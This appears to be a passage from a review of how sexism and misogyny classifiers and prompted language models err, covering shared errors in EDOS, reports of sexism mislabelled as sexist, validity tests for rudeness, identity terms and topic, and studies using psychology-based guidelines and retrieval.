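Two classifiers with the same macro-F1 can make different mistakes, such as missing sexist compliments or flagging complaints about harassment. The texts that a classifier gets wrong are therefore evidence of what it detects, and mistakes that many classifiers share are better evidence than mistakes that only one makes. The EDOS competition produced a useful set of shared mistakes because 84 teams submitted systems that labelled the same 4,000 test posts.

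### The posts that all ten of the best systems got wrong

Kirk and colleagues compared the ten best systems on the yes-or-no task and found 162 posts that all ten had labelled wrongly. The systems missed sexism in 100 of these posts (61.7%) and raised a false alarm in the other 62. These posts are the hardest ones rather than a typical sample of errors, because each system also made mistakes that some of the others avoided. The winning system's macro-F1 of 0.87 corresponds to about 370 errors if it missed sexism and raised false alarms equally often.

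Animosity, the category for implicit or subtle sexism, accounted for 41% of the missed posts and 34% of the sexist test posts. Kirk and colleagues say this is expected, because animosity is often implicit and threats are usually explicit. The pattern changes slightly when the misses in each category are divided by the category's size.

| Category | Sexist test posts | Missed by all ten systems | Share missed |
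|---|---|---|---|
| Prejudiced discussion | 94 | 16 | 17% |
| Animosity | 333 | 41 | 12% |
| Threats, plans to harm and incitement | 89 | 9 | 10% |
| Derogation | 454 | 34 | 7% |

The systems did worst on prejudiced discussion, which includes the denial of discrimination and is the closest of the four categories to modern sexism. They missed threats about as often as sexist posts in general (10%), so explicitness alone can't explain which posts they missed. The rates for the two smallest categories are rough, but the gap between prejudiced discussion and derogation is unlikely to be due to chance.

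The miss rate for animosity probably understates how often the systems miss subtle sexism, because more than half of the posts in that category are casual slurs. If the systems caught all 182 of those, they missed 41 of the other 151 posts, or 27%. Kirk and colleagues don't report how many of the missed posts were slurs.

In HatEval, a 2019 competition on detecting hate against women and immigrants, 89.1% of the errors made by the three best systems were false alarms. Kirk and colleagues think the pattern reversed in EDOS because its sexist posts are more varied and subtle. That may be right, but the HatEval figure covers all the errors of three systems, while the EDOS figure covers only the errors that ten systems shared.

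### What a reading of 100 errors found

Two of the researchers read 100 of the 162 posts. They judged that the systems were wrong about 76 of them and the annotators about the other 24, although they thought nine of the 24 could be labelled either way. In 17 of the 24, the annotators had overlooked sexism that all ten systems flagged. In one of these posts, the writer speculated that birth control lets women have more sex with "the top guys", and the annotators seem to have missed the stereotype because it was presented as a guess.

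The sample therefore contained 41 apparent false alarms, of which 24 were real and 17, about two-fifths, were correct detections. But the two researchers knew that ten systems had disagreed with each label, which may have made them more willing to call the label wrong. A rereading by people who didn't know this would be more convincing.

The systems really had missed sexism in 52 of the 100 posts. Several of these looked like compliments, such as "STEM ain't hard, wamans can do it too!" Others were jokes, including one about a smart car that won't start when the wife is in the driving seat. The missed posts also included irony ("either you worship women or you're a misogynist"), slang, and less common insults such as "hag" and "witch".

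The joke never says that women drive badly, and the remark about STEM literally says that women can do science, so a reader has to infer the assumption behind each. Readers can recognize "hag" as an insult without any such inference, so the systems' trouble with it suggests that they also miss plain insults that are rare in the training data.

Asking a language model to reason about what a text implies can make it misclassify the text. *Language is Scary when Over-Analyzed* (2024) describes texts that Llama3-8B classified correctly until researchers prompted it to do this. One was an Italian tweet that called someone an anorexic liar, using the feminine form of "anorexic". The model generated the explanation that anorexia affects both men and women, then labeled the tweet as not misogynistic. The researchers inspected 50 such reversals in each language. Because they selected only cases where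 the model had failed, the examples show how this error happens but not how often.

### Two readings of the falling scores

The best EDOS scores fall from 0.87 on the yes-or-no task to 0.73 with four categories and 0.56 with eleven forms. Kirk and colleagues take this as a sign that high scores on yes-or-no tasks hide failures to tell one form of sexism from another, though they acknowledge that they can't separate real difficulty from the effect of very unequal class sizes.

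Having more options explains about a quarter of the fall. Kirk and colleagues' random-guessing baseline scored g = 0.45, 0.24 and 0.06 on the three tasks. Rescaling each best score F as (F − g)/(1 − g), so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect score gives 1, changes the three results to 0.77, 0.65 and 0.53. The total fall shrinks from 0.31 to 0.24.

The systems often confused derogatory descriptions with claims of innate difference, and aggressive attacks with casual slurs. These are four of the largest classes, so a lack of examples is not the obvious cause. The forms in each pair share stereotypes or slurs and differ mainly in tone or target. However, the largest class produced the most confusions and the smallest the fewest, as unequal class sizes alone would produce.

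Kirk and colleagues recommend an experiment with classes of equal size, which could separate the two explanations. But the training set has only 47 posts labelled as condescending explanations, so cutting every form of sexism down to that number would leave 517 posts. Researchers would first have to collect more examples of the rare forms.

Both explanations are probably partly right. Even the two lower scores, 0.73 and 0.56, are higher than a system would get on ordinary posts. The finer tasks contained only posts already known to be sexist, while a system working on ordinary posts would have to find the sexist ones first.

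### Reports of sexism and speech against it

The systems had wrongly flagged 24 of the 100 posts as sexist. Some of these posts opposed sexism, such as one complaining that women must always entertain men to avoid being attacked. Others described the Men Going Their Own Way movement, or criticised a particular woman for something she had done. One of these criticisms ends "Women can be dumb." The EDOS definition of derogation covers negative generalisations about women's intellect, so the systems may have been right to flag that post.

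Chiril, Moriceau and colleagues (2020) argued in *He said "who's gonna take care of your children when you are at ACL?"* that a report of a sexist act is not itself sexist and that platforms should not moderate it. The title is an example of such a report (ACL is a computational linguistics conference). They collected French tweets from October 2017 to May 2018, partly through hashtags that women used to describe harassment, such as #balancetonporc.

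Of the 11,834 tweets they kept, 4,047 had sexist content. Among these, 79.61% reported or denounced sexism, 19.27% made a sexist claim about women, and 1.12% addressed a sexist remark to its target. A filter that perfectly detected and removed sexist content would have deleted about four reports of sexism for every sexist tweet. The hashtags raised the share of reports, so this ratio won't hold for Twitter in general, but such a filter could delete more reports than sexist tweets during a campaign against harassment.

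Annotators agreed fairly well on the categories, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.71. The best model on the three-way task reached an F1 of 0.67 for reports but only 0.45 for sexist tweets, of which it found 39%. It was trained on only 637 sexist tweets. A two-step version, which checked first for sexist content and then for signs of a report, raised the macro-F1 from 0.66 to 0.72.

One of the most effective changes was to replace words for places, such as "métro", with a single tag. Women often mention where they were harassed, so a place is a useful sign of a report, but the tag may not help the models recognize reports that don't mention one. The models also misclassified ironic denunciations and reports that had no quotation marks or verbs such as "said".

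EXIST's yes-or-no task counts reports of sexism as sexist, so a classifier that flags one is right by EXIST's standard but wrong by Chiril and colleagues'.

### Language models and tweets about women MPs

Dutta and Banducci (2025), who had earlier worked on the review of sexism datasets, tested how language models handle speech against sexism. Their paper, *Online Anti-sexist Speech*, used 1,343 tweets directed at women in the British Parliament, taken from periods in 2022 around events likely to provoke sexism. In April, for example, a newspaper reported a claim that the Labour politician Angela Rayner had crossed and uncrossed her legs to distract the prime minister.

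Annotators labelled 112 tweets sexist, 108 anti-sexist and 1,123 neither. Each of five small open models (Mistral, Llama, Flan-T5, Qwen and Gemma) sorted the tweets into the same three classes, using four different prompts.

Mistral had the best macro-F1, at 0.54. Its accuracy with that prompt was 82%, while a program that always answers "neither" would score 84%. Only one of the 20 combinations of model and prompt beat that program. Mistral's average recall and accuracy together imply that it correctly labelled about 92% of the neutral tweets but only about 32% of the sexist and anti-sexist ones. By the same calculation, Llama correctly labelled about 58% of the sexist and anti-sexist tweets when its prompt included examples, but it mislabelled nearly half of the neutral ones.

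Dutta and Banducci conclude that the models frequently mistook anti-sexist speech for sexism. They give charts and examples as evidence but no overall rate. One tweet saying that Conservatives had "resorted to misogynist slurs" because a politician frightened them was labelled "sexist". The models also made the opposite error, labelling "But she is the right gender" as "anti-sexist" although the annotators considered it sexist. Both errors could come from relying on individual words, such as "misogynist" and "right".

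The labels are a weak point of the study. Three experts labelled each of 510 tweets, and Dutta and Banducci used the label with the fewest votes, to preserve less common views. If two experts called a tweet anti-sexist and one called it neutral, the final label was "neither", and a model that agreed with the two experts was marked wrong. Only one annotator labelled each of the other 833 tweets. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the largest are far smaller than today's leading systems. The results are therefore good evidence that this confusion happens, but not of how common it is now.

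### Testing for rudeness

False alarms and misses like these suggest that a detector may be responding to something that often accompanies sexism, such as rudeness, mentions of women or a particular topic. A test of discriminant validity has to vary one of these features while keeping the others as constant as possible.

For rudeness, researchers can write texts of four kinds, all of which mention women. The sentences here are invented.

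| | Sexist | Not sexist |
|---|---|---|
| Polite | "Women are happier when a man makes the decisions." | "The women on the committee meet on Tuesdays." |
| Rude | "Women are too bloody stupid to make decisions." | "Some bastard stole that woman's bike." |

With many sentences in each cell, the researchers compare the average scores of sexist and non-sexist texts that are equally rude, and of rude and polite texts that are equally sexist. A sexism detector should show a large difference in the first comparison and a small one in the second. If the rude but non-sexist sentence about the stolen bike scores higher than the polite but sexist claim about decisions, the detector is mostly measuring rudeness.

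Jigsaw never designed Perspective to measure sexism, so one would expect it to fail this test. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that Jigsaw defines a comment as toxic only if it is rude or unreasonable and also seems likely to drive people out of a conversation. The labelling instructions were looser, since annotators could call a comment toxic if it was rude or seemed likely to drive people away. Perspective also scores insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity, but Jigsaw defines each in only one sentence.

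A Perspective score of 0.8 doesn't mean a comment is twice as bad as one that scores 0.4. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw adjusted the scores using a dataset that was half toxic, unlike real discussions. Jigsaw also sometimes retrained the model without announcing it. When researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. A test of Perspective's discriminant validity therefore applies only to the version tested.

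*Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny* compared Perspective's scores with human labels on 5,000 widely shared tweets that mentioned the account of the actress Amber Heard, who had accused her former husband Johnny Depp of abuse. Its classification had four explicit kinds of misogyny, such as insults, and seven implicit kinds, such as sarcasm and distrust. Perspective missed much of the misogyny that contained no swear words.

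This fits the idea that Perspective measures rudeness, but the implicit classes are very broad. They include offering facts against a woman's account and expressing support for the man. Someone could do either because of the evidence in the case, without holding any general view of women. Some of the tweets that Perspective did not flag may not have been misogynistic, so the study probably overstates how much Perspective missed.

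Perspective is still available in early December 2026, but Jigsaw says in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that the service will remain active only until December 31 and that it won't provide direct help with moving to another tool. After that, nobody will be able to repeat Kirk and colleagues' selection of posts for EDOS, which relied heavily on Perspective's scores. Researchers can keep studying the scores that Hartmann and colleagues published for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, but they won't be able to score new texts with Perspective.

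### Testing for mentions of women

A detector can also learn to treat the word "women" as a sign of misogyny. Jigsaw's researchers found the same kind of error in 2018, when harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Nozza, Volpetti and Fersini studied the problem in misogyny detectors in *Unintended Bias in Misogyny Detection* (2019). According to Dutta and colleagues, the error occurs because words for a group of people have too much influence on a model, which then flags harmless texts containing them.

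Researchers have since tried, among other remedies, adding more texts with these words to the training data. But they need to know in advance which words cause trouble, and the added texts can introduce new biases. Another remedy is to replace the words with a neutral tag, which one study cited in the review did without losing accuracy. But if the same tag also replaces words for other groups, a model can no longer distinguish "women belong in the kitchen" from "chefs belong in the kitchen".

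The problem was still there in 2022, in the false alarms that Sen and colleagues found after training BERT on minimally edited examples.

In the simplest test, researchers fill the gap in the template "I sat next to a ___ on the train" with "woman", "man" and "teacher", and check whether the score changes. A large change shows that the word alone affects the score. No change is weaker evidence that the detector works, because a program that gives every text the same score would also pass.

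A stricter test uses only texts that mention women, some sexist and some harmless. It pairs every sexist text with every harmless one and measures how often the sexist text gets the higher score, counting ties as half. A detector that responds only to mentions of women will get 0.5, the same as guessing, and so will the rule that flags every text with a gendered word, if all the texts contain one. For a classifier that only answers yes or no, the result equals the average of the share of sexist texts flagged and the share of harmless texts not flagged. BERT's 0.55 on the HateCheck sentences about women was barely better than guessing.

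### Testing for topic

To test whether a detector relies on topic, researchers can train it on sexist and harmless texts about one subject, such as sport, and test it on texts about another, such as politics. They should keep the platform, definition and annotators the same. They also need to train a second detector on the new subject, because texts about that subject may be harder to classify. If the first detector does much worse than the second on the new subject, it was probably relying on the original subject.

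*A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media*, a Polish study from November 2026, made a similar comparison between general hate and misogyny. Two models, a Polish BERT and a similar model, HerBERT, learned from 800 posts in a collection of harmful content from the Polish site Wykop. They then labelled 174 Facebook comments about the controversy involving Anna Lewandowska.

| Training data | Test data | BERT, macro-F1 | HerBERT, macro-F1 |
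|---|---|---|---|
| General harmful content | General harmful content | 0.875 | 0.830 |
| General harmful content | Misogyny | 0.568 | 0.507 |
| Misogyny | Misogyny | 0.753 | 0.760 |

BERT's score fell by 0.307 on the misogyny comments. Even when trained on similar comments, it scored only 0.753, so about 0.12 of the fall may be because the test was harder. The remaining 0.185 comes from training on the wrong kind of data. For HerBERT, the corresponding figures are 0.07 and 0.253.

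Judging by their published scores, BERT missed more than half of the misogynistic comments, while HerBERT found nearly three-quarters of them but also flagged about two-thirds of the neutral comments. So training on general hate didn't produce one consistent error that a researcher could correct for, such as always missing polite misogyny.

Two models that other developers had trained to detect several kinds of unsafe content did better on the misogyny comments, without training on either dataset. HerBERT-Guard reached 0.686 and Bielik-Guard 0.632. Their training data included examples of hate among other harms, so broader training may help. They may also have been trained on far more text than the 800 posts, which could explain the advantage just as well.

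The Polish results don't show that misogyny itself caused the drop, because the training and test data also differed in other ways. The training posts came from Wykop, while the test comments came from Facebook and were about a single controversy. The harmful Wykop posts were ones that professional moderators had removed, whereas GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 labelled the Facebook comments and an expert settled their disagreements.

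The models trained on misogyny learned from the same discussions that supplied the test comments, so some of their gain could come from recognising how people talked about Lewandowska. Testing them on misogynistic and harmless comments about a different woman, from the same platform and labelled the same way, would show how much of the gain remains.

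## Language models given definitions from psychology

Most of the classifiers discussed so far learned what counts as sexist from labelled texts, but they also learned other features that distinguished the texts labelled sexist, such as the name of a contestant on a cooking show. With a large language model, a researcher can instead put a definition of sexism in the instructions and ask the model to label a text, without training it on labelled examples.

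### How a written definition becomes part of the classifier

A language model calculates the probability of each possible next word given the words before it. When those words are guidelines, a tweet and a request to answer "sexist" or "not sexist", the model usually gives the more probable answer. It estimates P(label | guidelines, text), using guidelines that anyone can read. A trained classifier estimates P(label | text), and what it has learned about sexism is spread over millions of weights.

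The guidelines are also easy to replace. To switch EDOS from its own definition to Glick and Fiske's, a team would have to relabel 20,000 posts and train a new classifier. With a language model, the team can swap a few paragraphs, keep everything else the same, and attribute any change in the labels to the new definition.

*Measuring Sexism in US Elections* (Fuchs, Noltenius and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to sort tweets about the 2020 and 2024 campaigns into five kinds of sexism. Its definition of "sexist" includes tweets that discuss sexism without being offensive, and one of the five kinds covers awareness and advocacy. This choice is questionable, but anyone who reads the definition can see that the total includes tweets against sexism and can subtract them.

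But the guidelines don't fully control the answer. A model learns from its training text how people ordinarily use a word like "misogynistic", and it may stick to that usage when the guidelines define the word differently. Researchers can measure this default by running the same model on the same texts without guidelines.

### Guidelines based on psychological theory

Deligianni, Horne and Doumas (2026) made that comparison with their own guidelines in *Using psychological theory to ground guidelines for the annotation of misogynistic language*. They object that schemes such as AMI's define misogyny by the writer's aim, such as discrediting or harassing women, so annotators have to guess at intentions and may miss a sexist remark by someone who means well. Their guidelines instead describe beliefs that psychologists have studied, and annotators look for those beliefs in the text.

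| Concept | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile sexism | Contempt for women, or the view that they exploit men | "Women are gold-diggers" |
| Benevolent sexism | Praise or protectiveness that ties women to traditional roles | "Women need men to protect them" |
| Gender essentialism | The belief that differences between the sexes are natural and fixed | "Men are naturally smarter than women" |
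| Toxic masculinity | Strict enforcement of male roles, including insults to a man's manliness | "Real men don't cry" |
| Gendered racism | Stereotypes about women of a particular race | "She is just an angry black woman" |
| Post-feminism | Denial that women still face inequality | "Men and women are already equal" |
| Backlash | The claim that feminism now oppresses men | "Feminism has gone too far" |

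The guidelines also cover internalised misogyny, meaning any of these beliefs when a woman holds them, so annotators shouldn't excuse a remark because its writer seems to be a woman.

Post-feminism is close to the denial of discrimination that Swim's modern sexism scale measures. Backlash covers much of what Tougas called neosexism. The scheme therefore includes the polite forms of sexism that abuse-based definitions leave out. It also includes "Real men don't cry", which some readers will not accept because the sentence doesn't mention women. Deligianni and colleagues don't count it as misogynistic to point out that more men than women die by suicide, unless the writer blames those deaths on women's progress.

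The study treats "sexism" and "misogyny" as interchangeable, and its models had to answer "misogynistic" or "non-misogynistic". Few people would ordinarily call "women are great caregivers" misogynistic. If a model answers "non-misogynistic" for such a sentence, it may be departing from the definition it was given or following the usual meaning of the label. Repeating the experiment with the label "sexist" would help distinguish these explanations.

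The researchers collected posts from four Reddit forums: one for men's rights activists, one for feminists, one for left-wing advocates of men's issues and one that opposes the men's rights movement. The forums discuss the same subjects from different sides, so topic words are less useful for identifying misogyny. Three annotators worked for four weeks without knowing which forum a post came from, and two of them read each post. Of about 520 posts in the final dataset, 224 (43%) were labeled misogynistic.

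Cohen's kappa was 0.68, excluding the first week, when the annotators were still learning. Deligianni and colleagues compare this favourably with the 0.48 that Guest and colleagues reported. But the annotators met every week, and the two datasets differ in their texts and share of misogyny, so the higher kappa can't be credited to the guidelines alone.

### The same models under different guidelines

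The experiment paired each of three sets of instructions with each of three sets of texts. The instructions contained the new guidelines, the guidelines from Guest and colleagues, which cover only abuse, or no guidelines. The texts were the new Reddit posts, about 6,500 Reddit comments from Guest and colleagues, and 93 statements based on the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory, of which 36 were hostile, 36 benevolent and 21 not sexist. The researchers kept the inventory's 22 original items and wrote the other 71 statements by rewording or reversing them.

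Llama 3.3, Mistral Large and Qwen2, all open models from 2024, did the labelling. They received the guidelines as summaries of at most 600 tokens (a few hundred words), written by another model, so the experiment did not test the full documents. The table gives their macro-F1 scores in that order.

| Texts | No guidelines | Guest and colleagues' guidelines | Psychology-based guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
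| Guest and colleagues' comments | 0.71, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.90, 0.93, 0.92 | 0.85, 0.82, 0.90 |
| New Reddit posts | 0.47, 0.53, 0.52 | 0.46, 0.47, 0.44 | 0.59, 0.60, 0.57 |
| Inventory statements | 0.77, 0.68, 0.65 | 0.52, 0.61, 0.55 | 0.61, 0.76, 0.68 |

Each set of guidelines did best on the texts that annotators had labelled using it. This is partly circular, but it shows that the models responded to the definition. Deligianni and colleagues also fitted a regression that separates misogynistic texts from harmless ones. The odds ratios from this regression can be converted into the probability that Llama labels a typical text correctly.

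| Texts | Guidelines | Misogynistic texts labelled correctly | Harmless texts labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Reddit posts | None | 50% | 60% |
| New Reddit posts | Guest and colleagues | 19% | 77% |
| New Reddit posts | Psychology-based | 70% | 59% |
| Guest and colleagues' comments | None | 91% | 65% |
| Guest and colleagues' comments | Guest and colleagues | 84% | 95% |
| Guest and colleagues' comments | Psychology-based | 93% | 75% |

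The same model detected 70% of the misogyny in the new posts when given a summary of the new guidelines, but only 19% when given a summary of the abuse-based ones. It did worse with the abuse-based guidelines than with none, because they excluded much of what the annotators had counted as misogyny. The paper reports a 2,257% advantage for the new guidelines on these posts, but that figure compares only the interaction terms of the regression. With the main effects included, the odds of a correct label are still about ten times as high with the new guidelines.

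The high scores on Guest and colleagues' comments are hard to reconcile with the regression. If Llama without guidelines wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless comments, and only one comment in ten was misogynistic, its macro-precision could not be much above 0.6, but the paper reports 0.83. The reported scores may give more weight to the larger class, so the regression is safer to rely on here.

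The inventory statements are a less circular test because their labels come from the questionnaire's scoring, not from either set of guidelines. There are only 93 statements, so the published precision, recall and F1 are enough to work out how many each model classified correctly. These are the totals for the three models together.

| Guidelines | Sexist statements flagged, of 216 | Non-sexist statements left unflagged, of 63 |
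|---|---|---|
| None | 182 (84%) | 36 (57%) |
| Guest and colleagues | about 130 (60%) | about 40 (63%) |
| Psychology-based | 192 (89%) | 29 (46%) |

Deligianni and colleagues conclude that their guidelines improved detection without adding false alarms. On these statements, though, the guidelines seem to have made the models more likely to flag any statement, sexist or not. Mistral caught all 72 sexist statements but also flagged 12 of the 21 non-sexist ones, and Llama did worse on both kinds than it had with no guidelines. The average of the two percentages falls from 71% without guidelines to 67% with the new ones. With only 21 non-sexist statements, this is weak evidence that the guidelines did harm, but it doesn't support the claim of improvement either.

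The paper labels hostile and benevolent statements separately but doesn't give separate results for them. It's therefore unclear whether the new guidelines helped with benevolent sexism, which was one of the main reasons for writing them.

Even with the guidelines that the annotators had used, no model scored above 0.60 on the new posts. Deligianni and colleagues attribute this to the models' built-in bias towards the mainstream view of misogyny. But Llama flagged 71 of the 72 sexist inventory statements by default, which fits this explanation poorly. Long posts that argue about feminism may be harder to classify than one-sentence beliefs, and a short summary is a poor substitute for four weeks of practice and discussion.

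### Ambivalent sexism in parliamentary speeches

Khursheed and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a prompt based directly on Glick and Fiske's theory, which distinguishes hostile and benevolent forms of paternalism, gender differentiation and heterosexuality. Claude first classified each speech by whether it concerned women's political rights and which side the speaker took. It then labelled the relevant speeches separately for hostile and benevolent sexism. For each type it found, it had to name at least one of the six forms and quote a supporting passage. It also received up to five speeches before and after the one it was classifying.

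In the random sample of 300 speeches, 66 were sexist according to the two annotators' final labels, and Claude flagged 39. Its precision was between 0.77 and 0.86 and its recall between 0.43 and 0.46, depending on the label. For sexism of either kind, this works out to 30 sexist speeches found, 36 missed and nine speeches wrongly flagged. Claude did no better on hostile sexism, finding 12 of 28 speeches, so the politeness of benevolent sexism can't be the only reason for its low recall.

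Some of the misses may come from the prompt, which describes benevolent sexism as idealising women and using this to justify restricting their roles. That condition is stricter than the one in the annotators' table. Others come from the first step, in which Claude judges whether a speech is relevant. In 1913 a Mr Goldman objected to a bill that combined voter registration with the franchise. Claude classed the speech as irrelevant and so never checked it for sexism, but the annotators saw a delaying tactic and labelled it hostile.

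That example also shows that the annotators sometimes inferred a lot. Before they discussed their disagreements, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.30 for hostile sexism and 0.27 for benevolent sexism. The table compares these values with the models' agreement with the final labels.

| Comparison | Hostile sexism, kappa | Benevolent sexism, kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators with each other, before discussion | 0.30 | 0.27 |
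| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with final labels | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 with final labels | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek V3 with final labels | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with final labels | 0.42 | 0.38 |

The models were compared with labels that two people had already discussed and corrected, so their higher figures don't mean that they labelled better than a person. A fairer test would also compare each annotator's first labels with the final ones.

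Of the models, all given the same prompt, DeepSeek agreed best with the final labels on hostile sexism and worst on benevolent sexism. The choice of model can therefore change which form of sexism a study detects, even when the written definition stays the same. These models are newer than those in Deligianni and colleagues' experiment but older than the leading systems of late 2026, so their recall may not hold for their successors.

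### Whether the labels are just sentiment

Khursheed and colleagues checked whether Claude was simply labelling angry speeches hostile and warm ones benevolent by running a standard sentiment classifier on the 886 speeches that Claude had flagged in the full collection. The classifier rated 87% of the hostile speeches and 77% of the benevolent ones as negative. Among speeches against women's political representation, the figures were 88% and 86%, so sentiment barely distinguished the two labels there.

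This is quite different from Jha and Mamidi's tweets, where a sentiment program rated most of the benevolent class as positive. A member of Parliament could praise women's purity in the middle of a long, angry speech about why they shouldn't vote.

The length of the speeches also limits the check, since the sentiment of a whole speech may reveal little about the sentence that led to the label. Another 212 speeches had both labels and counted in both groups, which makes the groups look more alike. Running the sentiment classifier on the quotations that Claude had to copy out would be a better test. If the benevolent quotations were mostly positive and the hostile ones mostly negative, tone could still explain much of the difference between the labels.

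### When the prompt already contains the theory

Khursheed and colleagues found that 54% of the speeches against women's representation contained sexism, compared with 21% of the speeches in favour. Of the sexist speeches in favour, 81% had only the benevolent label. Most of the sexist speeches against were either hostile or both hostile and benevolent. The researchers present this pattern as the one ambivalent sexism theory predicts. In Jacobs and Wallach's terms, it is evidence of hypothesis validity, because the scores support what researchers already had reason to believe.

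A confirmed prediction supports a measurement only to the extent that the prediction could have failed. The prompt defines one form of hostile sexism as the view that women are incompetent and need male control. Arguing that women are unfit to vote already comes close to meeting that definition. A speaker who wants women to vote can't easily argue that they are incompetent, so any sexism in the speech will more often take the form of praise. Much of the link between opposing women's suffrage and hostile sexism could therefore follow from the definitions, whether or not the theory is right.

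Claude's training text probably also included descriptions of Glick and Fiske's work. Claude could recognise a speaker's side and choose the kind of sexism that usually goes with it. The prompt tells Claude to judge only the speech, but the speech generally reveals the speaker's side.

Khursheed and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the human labels on the 300 speeches. Of the 30 opposing speeches, 23 contained sexism, and 21 of those involved hostility. Of the 96 supporting speeches, 36 contained sexism, and 33 of those were purely benevolent. This is good evidence that quirks in Claude's labels did not create the pattern, but the circularity remains because the annotators used the same theory and could also see which side each speaker took.

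A stronger test would hide the speaker's position from the annotators. Researchers could give new annotators only the quotations and ask whether each one degrades or idealises women, without mentioning the theory or the suffrage debate. They could also check the labels against something outside the speeches, such as how members voted on later bills about women's pay or property. Until such tests are done, the pattern mildly supports the labels. Precision and recall on the 300 speeches are better evidence of the labels' accuracy.

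### A good yes-or-no score with poor finer labels

*Beyond Binary Classification* (De Grazia, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models can tell kinds of sexism apart, using FineMuSe, a set of 828 Spanish videos from TikTok, BitChute and YouTube Shorts. The categories are stereotypes, denial of inequality and rejection of feminism, discrimination over sexual orientation or gender identity, and objectification. A video can belong to several. Videos that criticise sexism or report an experience of it count as non-sexist.

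The second category is explicitly based on neosexism. There is no category for benevolent sexism, so a video about women's need for protection would probably count as a stereotype. De Grazia and colleagues cite earlier work by some of the same team, in which both people and models detected sexism better with a definition that listed several of its forms than with a simple one.

The models had written instructions but no training on the dataset. Some received only the transcript and caption, while others also received still frames from the video. Each cell in the table gives the result for TikTok and BitChute first, then for YouTube.

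| Model | Input | Yes-or-no accuracy | Macro-F1 on four categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | None | 50%, 50% | 0.32, 0.35 |
| Llama-3-70B | Text | 83%, 75% | 0.40, 0.41 |
| GPT-4o | Text | 78%, 77% | 0.62, 0.63 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Text | 85%, 81% | 0.52, 0.52 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Text and frames | 86%, 84% | 0.68, 0.73 |

On the TikTok and BitChute videos, Llama was better than GPT-4o at deciding whether a video was sexist but much worse at identifying the kind of sexism. Adding video frames barely changed Claude's yes-or-no accuracy but raised its score on the categories by 0.16. A researcher who looked only at the yes-or-no score would choose the wrong model for counting forms of sexism and would conclude that the frames hardly mattered.

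Objectification was the hardest category. In the errors that De Grazia and colleagues describe, the best model recognised the stereotypes in what was said but missed the objectification in the images. The category was also rare, and annotators disagreed about it, with kappa ranging from −0.01 to 0.49 across teams and platforms, so the models' low score may partly reflect unreliable labels. The researchers describe the best models as competitive with people, but they don't make the direct comparison, which would be to score individual annotators against the majority labels as they did the models.

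These models are from 2024 and early 2025. Fuchs and colleagues tested the still older GPT-4 in two ways. GPT-4 either chose directly between "non-sexist" and the five kinds of sexism, or first answered yes or no and then chose a kind. Its accuracy was 51.0% with the first method and 50.3% with the second, so asking the yes-or-no question first made no detectable difference.

Half of the 300 test tweets were ones the two methods had labelled differently, and only a tenth were ones both had labelled non-sexist. The accuracy figures therefore come from an unusually difficult sample. People also found it difficult, with a kappa of 0.39 between the first two annotators.

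### Labels and the reasons for them

A model can give the right label for a bad reason, and asking it to explain the label is one way to detect this. Crescenzi, Muti and colleagues (2026), in *RAGing Against Misogyny*, asked Llama-3.1-8B to detect and explain implied misogyny. They used 1,120 Italian Facebook comments on news about women and 2,344 English messages.

Understanding such comments often takes outside knowledge. One Italian comment, responding to a suggestion that Elena Cecchettin should be woman of the year, says that dignity lies in silence and complains that the show must go on. A former boyfriend had murdered Elena's sister Giulia, and Elena had publicly blamed patriarchal culture. Without this background, the model explained the comment as a claim that women are exploited to attract audiences. After it received a summary of the Wikipedia article on the murder, it gave a better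 answer, that women who speak publicly about their suffering lack dignity.

The researchers used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. They compared Wikipedia, a dictionary of slang and two feminist books, including Manne's *Down Girl*, as sources. The model therefore sometimes received a passage of Manne's theory chosen to suit the comment instead of a fixed definition.

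Without retrieval, the best recall on the Italian comments was 0.891, when the prompt included the news headline. With passages from the feminist books, it rose to 0.923. On the English messages, passages from the same books reduced recall from 0.966 to 0.723. All the texts in both collections are misogynistic, so a program that answered yes to everything would have a recall of 1. The figures therefore can't show whether retrieval made the model better at telling misogyny from harmless text or only changed how often it answered yes.

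The explanations are more informative. Two of the researchers rated the explanations for 100 texts per language for faithfulness, on a scale from 0 to 2, without knowing which system had produced each one. Without retrieval, the Italian explanations averaged 0.59, closer to "unsupported" than to "correct". The model had labelled about nine in ten Italian comments correctly, but in the rated sample it often could not explain why a comment was misogynistic. The sample favoured texts for which the search had found plenty of material, so the average may not hold for the whole collection.

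Passages from the feminist books raised the Italian average to 0.93 but made almost no difference in English (1.36, against 1.35). The raters also preferred explanations with retrieval to those without by 88 to 18 in Italian and 86 to 27 in English, not counting ties. These totals are skewed towards retrieval, because the raters chose among up to three explanations with retrieval and only one without. When the comparison is limited to one source at a time, the raters chose explanations based on the feminist books 41% of the time in Italian and 54% in English, against 22% and 46% for explanations without retrieval.

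Retrieval can also mislead a model. One Italian comment minimised women's fear of violence by claiming that men get beaten up for a single wrong word. The search matched the comment to an unrelated slang term for exposing one's breasts. A larger model might ignore such a passage or already know about the Cecchettin case. Crescenzi and colleagues' main experiments used only one small model from 2024, so they don't show whether either is true.

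### Asking a model to answer as someone else

*Demographic Biases and Gaps in the Perception of Sexism* (Tavarez-Rodríguez, Sánchez-Vega and López-Monroy, 2025) tested whether a language model told to answer as different people could stand in for a varied panel of annotators. The study used 7,958 EXIST tweets and two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B. Each prompt gave the model a demographic profile, such as a woman aged 18 to 22 from Italy. The study collected six such answers per tweet and correlated the share of "yes" votes with the share among the six human annotators.

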